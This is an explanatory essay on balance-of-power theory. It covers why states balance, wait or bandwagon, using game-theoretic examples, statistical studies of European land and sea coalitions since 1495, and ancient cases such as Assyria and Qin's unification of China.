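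States had combined against France while it was strong, but France beat those earlier coalitions. The coalition that succeeded came together after a few states had already done much to weaken France, including Russia and Spain, which were fighting on their own soil.

France was still dangerous in the summer of 1813. Napoleon had raised a new army and beaten the Russians and Prussians twice in May. Austria tried to negotiate a settlement that would have reduced his power in central Europe, and went to war when he rejected its terms. This looks more like balancing than joining a certain winner. The German princes changed sides later. Bavaria did so on 8 October, about a week before the battle of Leipzig, and most of the others followed after Napoleon lost it. Like Germany's partners in 1944, they seem to have been saving themselves from a losing alliance.

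The coalition held together partly because France was weak, but also because the allies greatly outnumbered the French and, for most of 1813, put defeating Napoleon ahead of their territorial disputes. They also combined their armies under a unified command, so that no member could easily take its troops home mid-campaign, as Russia had done in 1799.

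## Why a weaker state may wait or join the stronger side

After Russia withdrew its troops in 1799, Britain and Austria went on fighting France. Any damage they did to France also made Russia safer, even though Russia was no longer fighting. Economists call this a collective-action problem. Every member of a group would gain if everyone contributed, but each does better by leaving the work to others.

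Suppose that five states face the same dominant power and that each would gain 10 from its defeat. A state that joins the war loses 4 and raises the chance of victory by 20 percentage points. If all five join, victory is certain and each ends up 6 better off. But joining raises a state's own expected gain by only 2 (20 per cent of 10), which is less than the 4 it loses. Each therefore stays out, and nobody stops the dominant power. A state strong enough to raise the chance of victory by 50 points would join out of self-interest, because its expected gain would rise by 5, more than the 4 it would lose.

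This helps explain why great powers balanced more often than small states did. But free-riding cannot explain why, in August 1914, several great powers rushed into a war that began with a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

### Buck-passing and chain-ganging

Waltz argued that when there are several great powers, they may make either of two errors. Each may leave it to the others to stop an aggressor, as happened before the Second World War, or may follow a reckless ally into war because it would be in danger without that ally, as happened before the First. In *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, Christensen and Snyder called the second error chain-ganging, after prisoners chained together who all fall if one does. They objected that a theory compatible with both errors cannot explain why a government made one rather than the other.

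They answered that the choice depends on whether governments believe attackers or defenders have the advantage. Governments that think attack is easy fear that an ally might collapse within weeks, so they must help at once and with everything they have. Those that think defence is stronger can wait, because they expect the ally to hold out alone and even a victorious aggressor to be exhausted.

Russia is their best comparison, because it faced a similar choice twice. Before both world wars, Germany seemed likely to attack France first and Russia later. Before 1914, Russian planners came to fear that Germany would rout France, so Russia invaded East Prussia that August before its army had fully mobilised, and lost a force of a hundred thousand men at Tannenberg. In 1939 Stalin stood aside because he expected France and Britain to hold Germany for a long time, and the French collapse of 1940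 astonished him.

This comparison also counts against some simpler explanations. The tsar and republican France were close allies despite their ideological differences, which weakens the case that ideology kept Stalin from allying with France. Stalin continued to stand aside after the Soviet Union gained a border with Germany in September 1939, so the earlier lack of a border does not fully explain his choice. Russia tightened its alliance with France after concluding that Germany would attack France first, so states did not balance only when they thought they were next.

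The evidence is weaker for France. It did not fight in September 1938, when a German attack on Czechoslovakia would have left only eight German divisions facing France, and the French would have outnumbered them by about seven to one. A year later France went to war over Poland, although Germany by then had 35 divisions in the west and had increased the number of bunkers on its border from 517 to 11,283. France's military prospects had worsened, but Britain had now promised to help.

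French generals also changed their estimates to suit their listeners. During the 1938 crisis General Maurice Gamelin, the chief of staff, told French politicians that attacking the German fortifications would be "a modernized Somme", after the bloody battle of 1916, but he told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that a joint offensive would succeed. Christensen and Snyder conceded that in France the wish to pass the buck often shaped estimates of how strong the defence was, rather than the other way round. They still thought the French sincerely believed that France and Britain together could hold off Germany. But if governments adjust their military beliefs to fit policies they already prefer, those beliefs explain less of their policy than the comparison with Russia suggests.

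Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), doubted that states fail to balance mainly because of buck-passing. They used a formal model to argue that states are more likely to delay balancing than to leave it to another state. In their account, Britain and France hoped that rearmament would put them in a better position against Germany in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938.

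We would expect a government that is only delaying to fight once its forces are ready, and one that is passing the buck to wait until another state commits. By that test France was mostly passing the buck, since it went to war in 1939 in a worse military position than in 1938 but with a firmer British promise. Britain's air policy looks more like delay. Chamberlain shifted spending from bombers to fighters after the 1938 crisis, and by the middle of 1939 he thought a German air attack would probably fail. But waiting also hurt both countries, because Czechoslovakia's 34 divisions, which might have fought Germany in 1938, were gone by the spring of 1939.

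### Powell's model of three choices

These explanations mainly concern whether a state balances now or waits. Political scientist Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) uses game theory to compare both choices with joining the attacker.

His model of alignment has three states. One of them, a potential attacker, decides whether to attack and whom. If it attacks one of the other two, the third can fight beside the victim, fight beside the attacker or stay out. Fighting causes losses and changes how power is distributed among the survivors. They then bargain, and a stronger survivor can demand better terms.

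The third state therefore faces a trade-off. If it joins the stronger side, it is more likely to win, but its partner may then no longer need it, which is the danger Waltz described. If it joins the weaker side, it is less likely to win but will be better placed if it does. If it waits, it avoids the losses of fighting but must face the winner alone.

Powell found no general tendency to balance. Waiting was often the best choice when armies gained little by fighting together. When they gained a lot, staying out became more dangerous. But the gain also made the attacker a more useful partner, so joining it could be better than opposing it. Balancing made most sense when the attacker was much readier to use force than the victim, because the attacker would then be a worse neighbour after winning than the victim would.

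In Powell's model, states act in their own interests under anarchy, much as Waltz assumed, but they often do not balance. Waltz's prediction that states will balance therefore requires more than his two conditions, anarchy and a wish to survive. The model cannot show how often real states balanced, waited or joined the stronger side.

### A worked example

This example illustrates the trade-off but is not Powell's model. A strong state with a power of 50 attacks a target with a power of 30, while a bystander with a power of 20 decides what to do. Each side's chance of winning is proportional to its power, and the winner absorbs the loser. The strong state is the only threat to the bystander, whose only goal is survival.

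If the bystander balances, the two sides are equal at 50 each, so it survives with probability 0.5.

If the bystander waits, the strong state has a 50/80, or 0.625, chance of beating the target and growing to 80. Let *q* be the chance that the strong state then attacks the bystander, which it would defeat with probability 80/100, or 0.8. The bystander is lost only if the strong state wins the first fight, attacks again and wins the second. The probability of this is 0.625 × *q* × 0.8, or 0.5*q*, so the bystander survives with probability 1 − 0.5*q*.

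If the bystander joins the strong state, they have 70 against the target's 30 and win with probability 0.7. If they lose, the target absorbs them both. If they win, the strong state takes all the target's power and attacks its helper with probability *s*, and such an attack succeeds with probability 0.8. The bystander therefore survives with probability 0.7(1 − 0.8*s*).

| Bystander's choice | Chance of survival | If the strong state never attacks it afterwards | If it attacks half the time | If it always attacks |
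|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 1 − 0.5*q* | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Join the strong state | 0.7(1 − 0.8*s*) | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Under these assumptions, waiting is never worse than balancing, however power is distributed and even if the strong state is certain to attack the bystander next. The tie in the last column therefore doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Let *S*, *T* and *B* be the power of the strong state, its first target and the bystander. If the bystander waits and is certain to be attacked, it is lost if the strong state wins twice, which has probability *S*/(*S* + *T*) × (*S* + *T*)/(*S* + *T* + *B*). This simplifies to *S*/(*S* + *T* + *B*), the same as the strong state's chance of beating the other two together.

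The target would much prefer the bystander to fight, since that would raise the target's chance of survival from 0.375 to 0.5. But fighting lowers the bystander's own chance of survival whenever the strong state might otherwise leave it alone.

Balancing becomes worthwhile if the allies are stronger together than the sum of their forces, perhaps because the strong state must divide its army between two fronts. If fighting together multiplies their combined strength by 1.5, they have 75 against the strong state's 50 and win with probability 0.6. Balancing is then better than waiting if *q* is above 0.8.

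Balancing also becomes worthwhile if wars are more decisive. Suppose the chance of winning is proportional to the square of each side's power, so that an advantage in strength counts for more. Two equal sides still have an even chance, so balancing gives 0.5 as before. But the strong state now beats the target with probability 0.74 and would then beat the bystander with probability 0.94. Balancing is better when *q* is above about 0.72, without any bonus for fighting together. Russia reasoned similarly in 1914, expecting Germany to defeat France quickly and come back stronger.

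Stalin's hopes in 1939 correspond to the opposite change, in which the strong state beats the target but gains nothing from its victory. It then faces the bystander with a strength of 50 rather than 80. A bystander that waits survives with probability 0.55 even if a second attack is certain, which is a better chance than balancing gives it.

### When joining the stronger side pays

In the example's original form, if the strong state is as likely to attack a helper as a bystander, a weaker state is always more likely to survive by waiting than by joining it. If *q* is below 0.6, waiting is better even when the strong state would never attack a helper afterwards. If the strong state is certain to attack a bystander, joining it is better only if *s* is below about 0.36.

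A bonus for fighting together does not always favour balancing. If the strong state and the bystander also fight 1.5 times as well together, they have 105 against 30 and win with probability 0.78. If *q* is 1, joining the strong state is then better than both waiting and balancing when *s* is below about 0.29.

A government that waits or joins the stronger side needs some reason to expect that the strong state will spare it. Promises are weak evidence, because the strong state will be freer to break them once it has won. Savic and Shirkey called this a commitment problem and argued that all balancing results from it, since a rising state that could bind itself to its promises could keep others from arming against it. The same problem makes it risky to join a rising state. Napoleon turned on his Spanish ally in 1808, and Stalin turned on the Baltic states in 1940, while Bavaria survived as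 a kingdom by changing sides in time.

The example so far assumes that the bystander wants only to survive. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, thought that many states join the stronger side for gain, so he defined bandwagoning broadly. He pointed out that scholars have mostly expected states to balance, while statesmen through the ages have expected them to bandwagon. A government that wants a neighbour's province may accept a lower chance of survival to get it, or may think the risk is small because the war is nearly won. If we counted only survival, Denmark's return to the war against Sweden in 1709 and Italy's attack on France in 1940 would look more foolish than they seemed at the time.

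Savic and Shirkey expected states to bandwagon with a rising power if they depended on it for trade and had no good substitute, or if they were cut off from possible allies. Much of east-central Europe met both conditions in the late 1930s. Because both were present, and Germany was also nearby and dangerous, we cannot tell from this period how much trade contributed on its own. The two conditions also overlap with Walt's conditions for bandwagoning.

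### Conditions that favour joint balancing

In the historical studies, the most clearly supported condition for a bystander to oppose the stronger power is that it is strong enough to change the result. Austria repeatedly returned to the war against France, while most small states in both world wars stayed neutral until someone attacked them. Strength alone was not enough, however, since Prussia stayed out of the coalition of 1805.

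Balancing is also more attractive when a state expects to be attacked next. Britain and France gave their 1939 guarantees only after Germany had shown that it wanted more than territory inhabited by Germans. But Reiter found that the level of threat had little effect on whether small states sought allies. Both can be true if a small state that expects an attack sees no alliance that would save it. In the example, a high *q* makes waiting dangerous without making balancing any safer.

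Expecting wars to be quick and decisive encourages states to balance, but mainly before the stronger state has won such a war. This expectation drew the great powers together before 1914, when France was undefeated and Russia could still hope to save it. Once the stronger state has won, the weaker state's likely ally has already been defeated, as Prussia found after Austerlitz and Romania after the fall of France.

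Allies must also be able to add to each other's strength. Greece did not expect this when it refused a small British force in 1941, but France's opponents in 1813 could combine their armies. Individual cases support this condition well, but it is hard to measure before a war. A historian who knows which coalition won may also overestimate how well its members expected to fight together.

In the example, the bystander also had nothing to fear from the target. But if the target absorbs the strong state after they defeat it together, it might then attack the bystander. If it does so half the time, the bystander's chance of surviving by balancing falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Many German princes had this problem in 1785, since the obvious partner against Austria was Prussia, which they also feared. Poland had it in 1939, when it refused to let Soviet troops cross its territory to fight Germany. States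 that fear one another as much as they fear the strongest may all prefer not to ally.

Finally, states can gain more from a coalition that prevents a war than from one that fights it. Suppose the strong state attacks only if its chance of winning is above 0.6. It would attack the target alone, with a 0.625 chance of winning, but not the target and the bystander together, with a 0.5 chance. If the bystander could credibly promise to fight, both would be safe without a war. But the bystander would rather wait once a war has begun, and the strong state knows this. An alliance treaty may not be enough to convince the strong state otherwise, since France had one with Czechoslovakia in 1938 and did not defend it. Troops stationed on the ally's territory are more convincing because they would be in the fighting from the start.

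If an attacker expects others to stay out, it has more reason to attack. Ruggiero (2023) included this effect in a formal model and estimated it using international disputes from 1816 to 2014. He found that countries sided with the stronger power, and that economic ties made potential participants less willing to fight, which kept wars smaller but also encouraged more attacks. His estimates depend on the model's assumptions about why states join, but they suggest that failing to balance can be harmful even when every state that stays out is acting sensibly.

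## Statistical counts of European and naval coalitions since 1495

Ruggiero's estimates begin in 1816, after many of the wars that made the balance of power famous. Jack Levy and William Thompson, two American political scientists, went back to 1495, when Spain, the Holy Roman Emperor and several Italian states formed a league against a French invasion of Italy. In a 2002 conference paper, *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000*, they remarked that researchers had rarely if ever tested systematically whether states balance against concentrations of power. They published the finished study in 2005 under almost the same title, with data for 1495 to 1999.

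### Coalitions against the leading land power

Levy and Thompson wanted a version of the theory that nearly all its supporters and critics would accept. They settled on the claim that Europe's great powers combine against any one of them that comes close to dominating the continent. This claim is narrower than Waltz's theory because it leaves out small states and leading powers that are not close to dominance.

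Levy and Thompson measured how close a state had come to dominance by its share of all the great powers' soldiers. If the leader has 200,000 soldiers and the great powers together have 600,000, its share is one third. They used armies because only an army can occupy a rival's territory, and because historians have better figures for soldiers than for economic output before 1800. But a count of soldiers misses differences in training and command, which mattered a great deal in 1805 and 1940. Levy and Thompson then checked whether other great powers had allied against the leader. They did not count states that only built up their own forces, so the test covers external but not internal balancing.

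Levy and Thompson found no general tendency to ally against whichever state had the largest army, but great powers did tend to combine once the leader held about a third or more of the great powers' total military strength. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), they described this result as systematic balancing against land powers that approached hegemony, but not against weaker leaders. Even a very strong leader did not always face a coalition, as when Napoleon met little opposition from the continental great powers between 1807 and 1812.

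Some simple arithmetic suggests why a third might matter. Suppose there are five great powers and the four behind the leader are equally strong.

| Leader's share of total strength | Strength of the other four together, compared with the leader | Number of the four needed to match the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 4 times | 1 |
| 33 per cent | 2 times | 2 |
| 40 per cent | 1.5 times | 3 |
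| 50 per cent | Equal | 4 |

When all five powers are equal, any of them can hold off the leader alone. If the leader has a third of their combined strength and the other four split the rest evenly, two of them must combine to match it. If it has half, all four must combine, and the coalition fails if one stays out or changes sides. So as the leader grows stronger, the others have more reason to join a coalition, but assembling one becomes harder. This may partly explain why Napoleon's opponents needed so many attempts to defeat him.

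The result is the best statistical support that balance-of-power theory has for Europe, but it counts coalitions, not the choices of individual states. If two of four possible members ally against the leader, a coalition has formed, yet only half the states balanced. France faced five coalitions before 1813 even though Austria, Prussia and Russia often stayed out of them. Levy and Thompson's finding is therefore compatible with Schroeder's claim that most states in a given crisis did something other than balance.

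War also affects both army size and coalition formation. Louis XIV's army at least doubled for the Nine Years War, which he fought against a coalition. A leader's share may therefore peak after its enemies have allied, and some of the association between large armies and hostile coalitions may come from the fighting itself. To rule this out, a researcher would need to compare each coalition with the leader's strength some years before the coalition formed.

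Five centuries also contain fewer independent cases than they seem to. Most of the strongest challenges came from Habsburg Spain, France, Germany and the Soviet Union. Two coalitions against Louis XIV with many of the same members are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### Coalitions against the leading sea power

Thompson's *Dehio, Long Cycles, and the Geohistorical Context of Structural Transition* combines two approaches and tests several of the German historian Ludwig Dehio's generalisations for 1494–1945. Dehio followed the land powers that tried to dominate Europe, while Thompson had long worked with scholars who traced the rise and fall of maritime powers in the world economy. On the combined view, Europe and the oceans form two connected systems, each with its own leader, and the strongest state in one may be a minor force in the other.

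Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, repeated their test for the oceans. They measured naval strength by each state's share of the main warships of the time, from armed sailing ships through battleships to aircraft carriers and missile submarines, using counts that Thompson had compiled with George Modelski. The leading sea power was the Netherlands for much of the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and later the United States.

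Levy and Thompson found that great powers allied against the leading sea power much less often than against a dominant land power. As naval strength became more concentrated, hostile coalitions became fewer and smaller, the opposite of what a general law of balancing would predict. Alliances with the sea leader were also larger and more frequent than alliances against it. They concluded that balancing theory holds for Europe and perhaps some other continents but not for the oceans, so they did not find it puzzling that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War.

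The comparison between alliances with the leader and alliances against it is the weaker part of this evidence. Five great powers can form ten pairs, of which four include the leader and six do not, but an alliance without the leader may be aimed at another state. If great powers paired off at random and only half of the alliances without the leader were aimed at it, there would be more alliances with the leader than against it. The decline in hostile coalitions as the leader grew stronger is harder to explain by chance.

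The results for land and sea also draw on some of the same events. When England joined Louis XIV against the Dutch in 1672, it sided with the strongest land power but fought the leading sea power. Austria and Spain then helped the Dutch, which meant balancing on land and allying with the leader at sea. Britain's coalitions against Napoleon fit this pattern, as does NATO, which allied the leading naval power with several states threatened by the Soviet army. Frequent alliances with the sea leader therefore partly follow from frequent balancing on land, and the two should not be counted as separate findings.

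### Armies and markets

Levy and Thompson attributed the difference to what armies and navies can do. Governments care most about their territory and their form of rule, and a large army can cross a border, seize land and overthrow a government. Maritime powers usually have smaller armies and less reason to use them against other great powers, because they build navies mainly to protect and expand trade. In their account, Britain wanted to stop any other power from controlling enough of the European continent's resources to challenge it at sea, but did not want to rule the continent itself.

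They quoted Norman Angell, a British writer who asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism". He answered that sea power did not encroach on social and political freedom. Angell was writing while Britain was at war with Germany, so his view is poor evidence of what the rest of the world thought. Schroeder's observation that Germany feared Russia more than Britain after 1860 is better evidence, because it concerns the choices of a state with no stake in praising the Royal Navy.

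According to Levy and Thompson, a great power might side with the sea leader for several reasons. It might want help against the dominant land power or another old rival. It might hope to trade with the richest economy, which often provides benefits that others can enjoy without paying for them, such as safer shipping. It might also want a share of the spoils if it expected the leader's side to win. Seeking help against a rival is balancing, and seeking spoils is bandwagoning in Schweller's sense, so which motive was more common cannot be inferred from the number of alliances with the sea leader.

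The main objection to this explanation is that sea powers have conquered a great deal of territory and hurt many states they did not conquer. Britain ruled India and much of Africa, and its navy forced China to open ports to foreign trade. A navy can also starve a country it can't invade, as the blockade of Germany after 1914 showed. Denmark was neutral until 1807, when a British expedition bombarded Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet. Denmark then allied with Napoleon.

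Levy and Thompson answered that economic dominance does not require political control, "certainly not over other great powers". They thought that states may resent being shut out of distant markets or having to trade on bad terms, but that these grievances were minor compared with the danger of invasion. This answer is reasonably convincing for Austria or Prussia, which had few colonies to lose, but much less so for India or China, whose rulers had good reason to fear a European fleet. Denmark was not a great power either, so its alliance with France does not count against the finding, but it suggests that the finding should not be extended to weaker states.

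France and Spain had more to fear from Britain because they had navies and overseas empires. Levy and Thompson expected this, writing that sea powers threaten one another more than they threaten the leading land powers. The clearest example is the American War of Independence. France allied with the American rebels in 1778, Spain joined France the next year, and Britain declared war on the Dutch in 1780. Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed a league to defend neutral shipping against British searches. For a few years Britain faced most of Europe's other naval powers without a major ally.

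In a doctoral thesis on the balance of power among early modern sea powers, Janzekovic found that governments measured one another's fleets and reacted when a rival's grew or shrank. This weakens any claim that naval strength caused no alarm. But a government can worry about a rival's fleet, and even build ships in response, without joining a coalition.

Naval leaders may also have faced few coalitions because most states could do nothing useful against them. Prussia in 1805 had a large army and almost no navy, so it could have added much to an alliance against France but very little to a naval war with Britain. Building a battle fleet took years and a great deal of money, which a continental state usually needed for its army. If this explanation is right, states may have tolerated the sea leader even when they disliked or feared it, because resistance looked hopeless.

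The two explanations make different predictions about states that had strong fleets but no territorial quarrel with the leader. These states should have left the leader alone if fear of invasion is what matters, but opposed it more often than states without fleets if the means of resistance matter more. The coalition of 1778–1780 somewhat supports the second explanation, although France and Spain also wanted to recover territory they had lost to Britain. Too few such states existed for the statistics to show which explanation is right.

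Later research on navies has mostly asked other questions. In War on the Rocks, an online strategy magazine, researchers summarised their statistical study from *Security Studies*, which found that countries with bigger navies had disproportionate political influence, measured by diplomatic recognition from other countries. This fits the idea that a leading sea power attracts partners. But opening an embassy is a much smaller commitment than signing an alliance, and wide trade may explain why a country has both many embassies and a large navy.

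### Whether great powers joined the stronger side

In *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (2004), Kevin Sweeney and Paul Fritz examined whether great powers that formed alliances in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries joined the stronger or the weaker side. They found that bandwagoning, in the broad sense of joining the stronger side, was more common than balancing. They thought shared interests explained this better than power did. Governments that want similar things have a reason to ally whether or not the alliance makes the balance more equal.

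This need not contradict Levy and Thompson's result for Europe, because the stronger side does not always include the strongest state. Suppose a state with a strength of 40 faces two allies with strengths of 25 and 20, and a fourth state, with a strength of 15, joins the allies. It has joined the stronger side, since the allies already had a combined strength of 45, but it has also combined with others against the strongest state. Sweeney and Fritz would count this as bandwagoning, while Levy and Thompson would count it as balancing. Walt had made a similar point about the coalitions of the two world wars.

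The two studies also cover different situations. Levy and Thompson found regular balancing only when one land power was close to dominating Europe, which was not the case in most years after 1815. A great power choosing an ally in the 1880s, for example, could follow its interests without much risk of helping another state conquer the continent. The two findings can therefore both be true, since states may have bandwagoned more in ordinary years and balanced more when one power was close to dominating Europe.

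Shared interests are also harder to measure than armies. Researchers often infer them from how similar two states' existing alliances are, or from how similarly they vote at the United Nations. UN voting records begin only in 1946, and using alliances to explain alliances risks circular reasoning. Morrow noted that a common enemy is itself a shared interest, so explanations based on interests and those based on threat will often predict the same treaty.

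*Dangerous balances, 1816–1989* (2002), an article on wars between great powers, reached a conclusion closer to Waltz's. Great powers heading for war generally used alliances to restrain a stronger third party and to add the strength of weaker states to their own. Because these states expected to fight, they had an unusually strong reason to seek help against a superior enemy. Sweeney and Fritz also included alliances that great powers made in quieter times, so both results can be correct.

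The same article found that dangerous balances arose between great powers that were roughly equal and not separated geographically. This supports Levy and Thompson's view that distance and water matter. It also means that even when balancing succeeded in making two neighbours equal, it did not necessarily make them safer.

### Threats from neighbours

Most of these tests assume that a great power faces one main danger. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on Europe from 1683 to 1913, objected that it usually faces at least two. A potential hegemon might one day subdue every state, but neighbours might much sooner take a province or, as happened to Poland between 1772 and 1795, the whole country. Such losses were much more frequent than bids for hegemony.

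Balancing against the potential hegemon can increase the danger from a state's neighbours, because it uses up soldiers needed on other borders and gives hostile neighbours a chance to ally with the hegemon. Bandwagoning can protect a state from its neighbours but makes the hegemon more likely to succeed. Frendem therefore expected a state to balance when balancing would not expose it to its neighbours and bandwagoning would bring hegemony closer. He expected it to bandwagon in the reverse situation, and to mix the two when both carried high risks. Austria faced this problem when it made its truce with Louis XIV in order to fight the Ottomans.

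Offshore states such as Britain have no land neighbours, and their main worry is that the continental powers might combine. Frendem expected them to prevent this by supporting some states and threatening others, a strategy he called "divide and deter", and to fight on the continent only if that strategy failed. This account is less flattering to the leading naval power than Levy and Thompson's. Such a power may have faced few coalitions partly because it worked to break them up.

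To test his theory of alliances, Frendem used the Correlates of War data, a standard academic record of alliances and wars since 1816. An alliance pools its members' strength and reduces the danger they pose to each other, but each member also takes on the others' enemies. He therefore predicted alliances from the position of all the great powers at once rather than from each pair separately. He compared his predictions with explanations based on ideology and religion, and tried different thresholds for two of his rules.

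He reported that the quantitative and historical tests supported his theory well. This should count somewhat in the theory's favor, because he tried to predict what individual states would do, which is harder than predicting whether a coalition will form somewhere. But the history was already well known when he built the theory, so a test on another continent would be more convincing. His period also ends before the two world wars.

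Frendem also thought that most outside powers would rather join the defender than the aggressor in a major war, unless they had their own quarrel with the defender or wanted the aggressor as an ally. Ruggiero's model instead pointed towards siding with the stronger power. But Ruggiero covered countries of every size, while Frendem studied only great powers, which can more easily turn a losing defence into a winning one.

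These studies provide little evidence about small states, because their datasets contain only great powers, of which Europe usually had between five and eight. Carter ran a separate statistical analysis of small states' alliances because early theories had concentrated on great powers and defenders of the existing order. Levy and Thompson's threshold of one third cannot predict what Belgium or Denmark will do. They would have found the same coalitions against Europe's leading land powers even if every small state had stayed neutral.

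## Balancing outside modern Europe

Levy and Thompson's figures come from Europe, but Waltz claimed his theory also held elsewhere, citing the Warring States of ancient China. As Victoria Hui points out in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), that system ended in 221 BCE, when the state of Qin finished conquering all the others.

In *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth set out to test balance-of-power theory on evidence that its inventors had not used. Two of the book's eight case studies are about Rome. Nine contributors also published a joint article that year, *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*.

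| System | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Assyria and its neighbours | 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated the Middle East, then collapsed |
| Greek city-states and Persia | Fifth century BCE | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Rome and the Mediterranean | Mainly from about 200 BCE | Rome came to rule the whole region |
| Northern India | About 600–232 BCE | One kingdom, Magadha, grew into an empire over most of the subcontinent |
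| China | 656–221 BCE | Qin conquered its rivals |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 CE | The Aztecs and Incas dominated their regions until Spain conquered them |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China predominated for most of the period |

Kaufman and colleagues called a system balanced if it had two or more leading powers. They defined hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, so a hegemon could control some neighbours and not others. They judged outcomes and behaviour separately.

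They defined balancing more strictly than Walt did. A state counted as balancing only if it acted to check the power that might come to dominate the whole system. Allying with that power against a nearer enemy counted as bandwagoning, even if the nearer enemy posed the more immediate danger. They also counted internal balancing, including attempts to copy the leading state's weapons and institutions.

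The book also tabulates how many decades different systems spent with one, two or more leading powers, to check whether its eight cases were unusual. According to *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019), this survey covers more than forty systems over 7,500 years, and balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. Europe was exceptional because no single power had dominated it. Hegemony was the usual outcome in the eight case studies, so they would exaggerate how often it occurred.

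A count of decades also does not directly measure how often states resisted. Suppose coalitions defeat four bids for hegemony over 200 years, then a fifth bid succeeds and the resulting empire lasts 400 years. Balancing defeats 80 per cent of the bids, but the system is balanced in only 20 of its 60 decades. The table is still good evidence against Waltz's view that lasting domination is nearly impossible.

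### The coalitions against Assyria

In 853 BCE the Assyrian king Shalmaneser III marched into Syria from what is now northern Iraq. About a dozen rulers sent troops to stop him at Qarqar, on the Orontes river. Most of the troops came from Damascus, Hamath and Israel. Shalmaneser claimed a great victory in his inscriptions, but a reference article from EBSCO calls the battle a defeat for him and adds that he failed five times to subdue Damascus and southern Syria. Each of the allied states was much weaker than Assyria, but their joint balancing worked for about ten years.

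The coalition broke up because of coups in two of its members. A usurper took power in Damascus, and in Israel an army officer named Jehu killed the royal family and made himself king. Jehu paid tribute to Shalmaneser in 841, so Damascus faced the next Assyrian attack alone, though it held out. When internal troubles later weakened Assyria, Damascus and Israel went to war with each other.

Tiglath-pileser III revived Assyria after 745 BC. He defeated Urartu, a strong kingdom to the north that had supported the Syrian city of Arpad against him, and took Arpad after a long siege. Israel at first paid him tribute. King Menahem raised the money by taxing every landowner 50 shekels of silver, according to the Biblical Archaeology Society's *Who Were the Assyrians?* But Israel soon joined Damascus and other states in a new coalition against him.

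Judah, Israel's southern neighbour, stayed out. According to the Bible, Damascus and Israel then attacked it, and its king sent Tiglath-pileser silver and gold and asked for help. Judah was arguably balancing under Walt's definition, because it acted against the neighbours that threatened it most, but the rule Kaufman and colleagues used counts it as bandwagoning with Assyria. Damascus fell in 732 and Israel in 722, while Judah survived as a vassal for more than another century. Waltz expected states to learn from the survivors, but here the survivor had submitted.

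Kaufman and colleagues thought that collective-action problems often kept coalitions against Assyria from holding together. The states closest to Assyria bore most of the fighting, while those farther away could hope that it would stop before reaching them.

Assyria's methods of government made these failures harder to repair. Its earlier kings had often taken tribute and gone home, which left the defeated states able to fight again. Tiglath-pileser turned many of them into provinces under his own governors and deported part of their population. Each annexation removed a possible member of the next coalition and could add taxes and soldiers to the Assyrian side. Kaufman and colleagues argued that a balance is easier to overturn when a conqueror can draw power from the territory it takes.

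A coalition eventually destroyed Assyria. According to Iravani Ghadim and Amiri Nejad (2025), Assyria collapsed suddenly after alliances formed against it. The Babylonians and the Medes, a people from western Iran, took the capital, Nineveh, in 612 BC. But Egypt sent troops to help Assyria, probably because it feared Babylon more by then. Assyria had also already been through a civil war so, as in 1813, the successful coalition formed when the dominant power was already in trouble.

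### How Qin divided its opponents

Hui compared China between 656 and 221 BCE with Europe between 1495 and 1815. Both systems were anarchic, and both had a balance of power that lasted for a long time. She therefore thought a theory of international politics should explain how balances fail as well as how they form.

In Hui's account, a state that seeks domination faces two obstacles, which she called the "logic of balancing". Other states may combine against it, and each further conquest may take more resources and bring in less. The attacker can overcome the first obstacle by dividing its opponents, using bribery, deception and brutality if necessary. It can overcome the second through what she called self-strengthening reforms, which enlarge the army, improve tax collection and make the administration more capable. Waltz had treated such reforms mainly as internal balancing, but Hui pointed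 out that the state seeking domination can use them too.

Qin, on the western edge of the Chinese states, began its most important reforms in the 350s BCE under the minister Shang Yang. The government registered households, taxed them directly and promoted soldiers for success in battle instead of noble birth. Other states had made similar reforms earlier, but Qin carried them further.

Qin's opponents saw the danger and tried to ally against it. Five states attacked Qin in 318 BCE but coordinated badly and lost. A few years later, according to the traditional histories, Qin promised the southern state of Chu 600 *li* of land if it broke its alliance with Qi, a powerful state in the east. Chu did so, and Qin's envoy then claimed to have offered only six *li*. Chu attacked Qin in anger and lost. Qi, Han and Wei were more successful in 296 BCE, forcing Qin to return territory.

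The strongest state was also not always easy to identify. In 284 BCE several states, including Qin, combined against Qi, which had just annexed a neighbour, and overran most of it. In balancing against Qi, the coalition removed the main obstacle to Qin. Kaufman and colleagues gave this uncertainty as a general reason why states fail to balance, since a system may contain several possible hegemons at once.

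A similar mistake helped Rome. Around 200 BCE Pergamum, Rhodes and Athens asked the Romans for help against Philip V of Macedon, who seemed the nearer danger. Rome defeated him, and within about fifty years it controlled Greece.

By the middle of the third century BCE, Qin was clearly the strongest Chinese state. In 260 it destroyed a large army from Zhao, its most formidable remaining rival. A five-state coalition defeated Qin in 247, but Qin reportedly paid agents to turn the king of Wei against the coalition's general, and the king dismissed him. Between 230 and 221 Qin conquered the remaining six states one after another. Qi stayed neutral while the other five fell, then surrendered.

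Qi Haixia, in *Balancing in Ancient China*, doubted that domestic reform explains why China was unified and Europe was not. The two regions differed in so many ways that any one difference might look like the cause. She compared Qin with Wei and Qi, two other rising states in the same system, because coalitions stopped both. In her view, Qin could not avoid all opposition but worked to prevent a coalition that could have destroyed it. It allied with distant states while attacking nearby ones, which made it seem less threatening to those it was not yet attacking.

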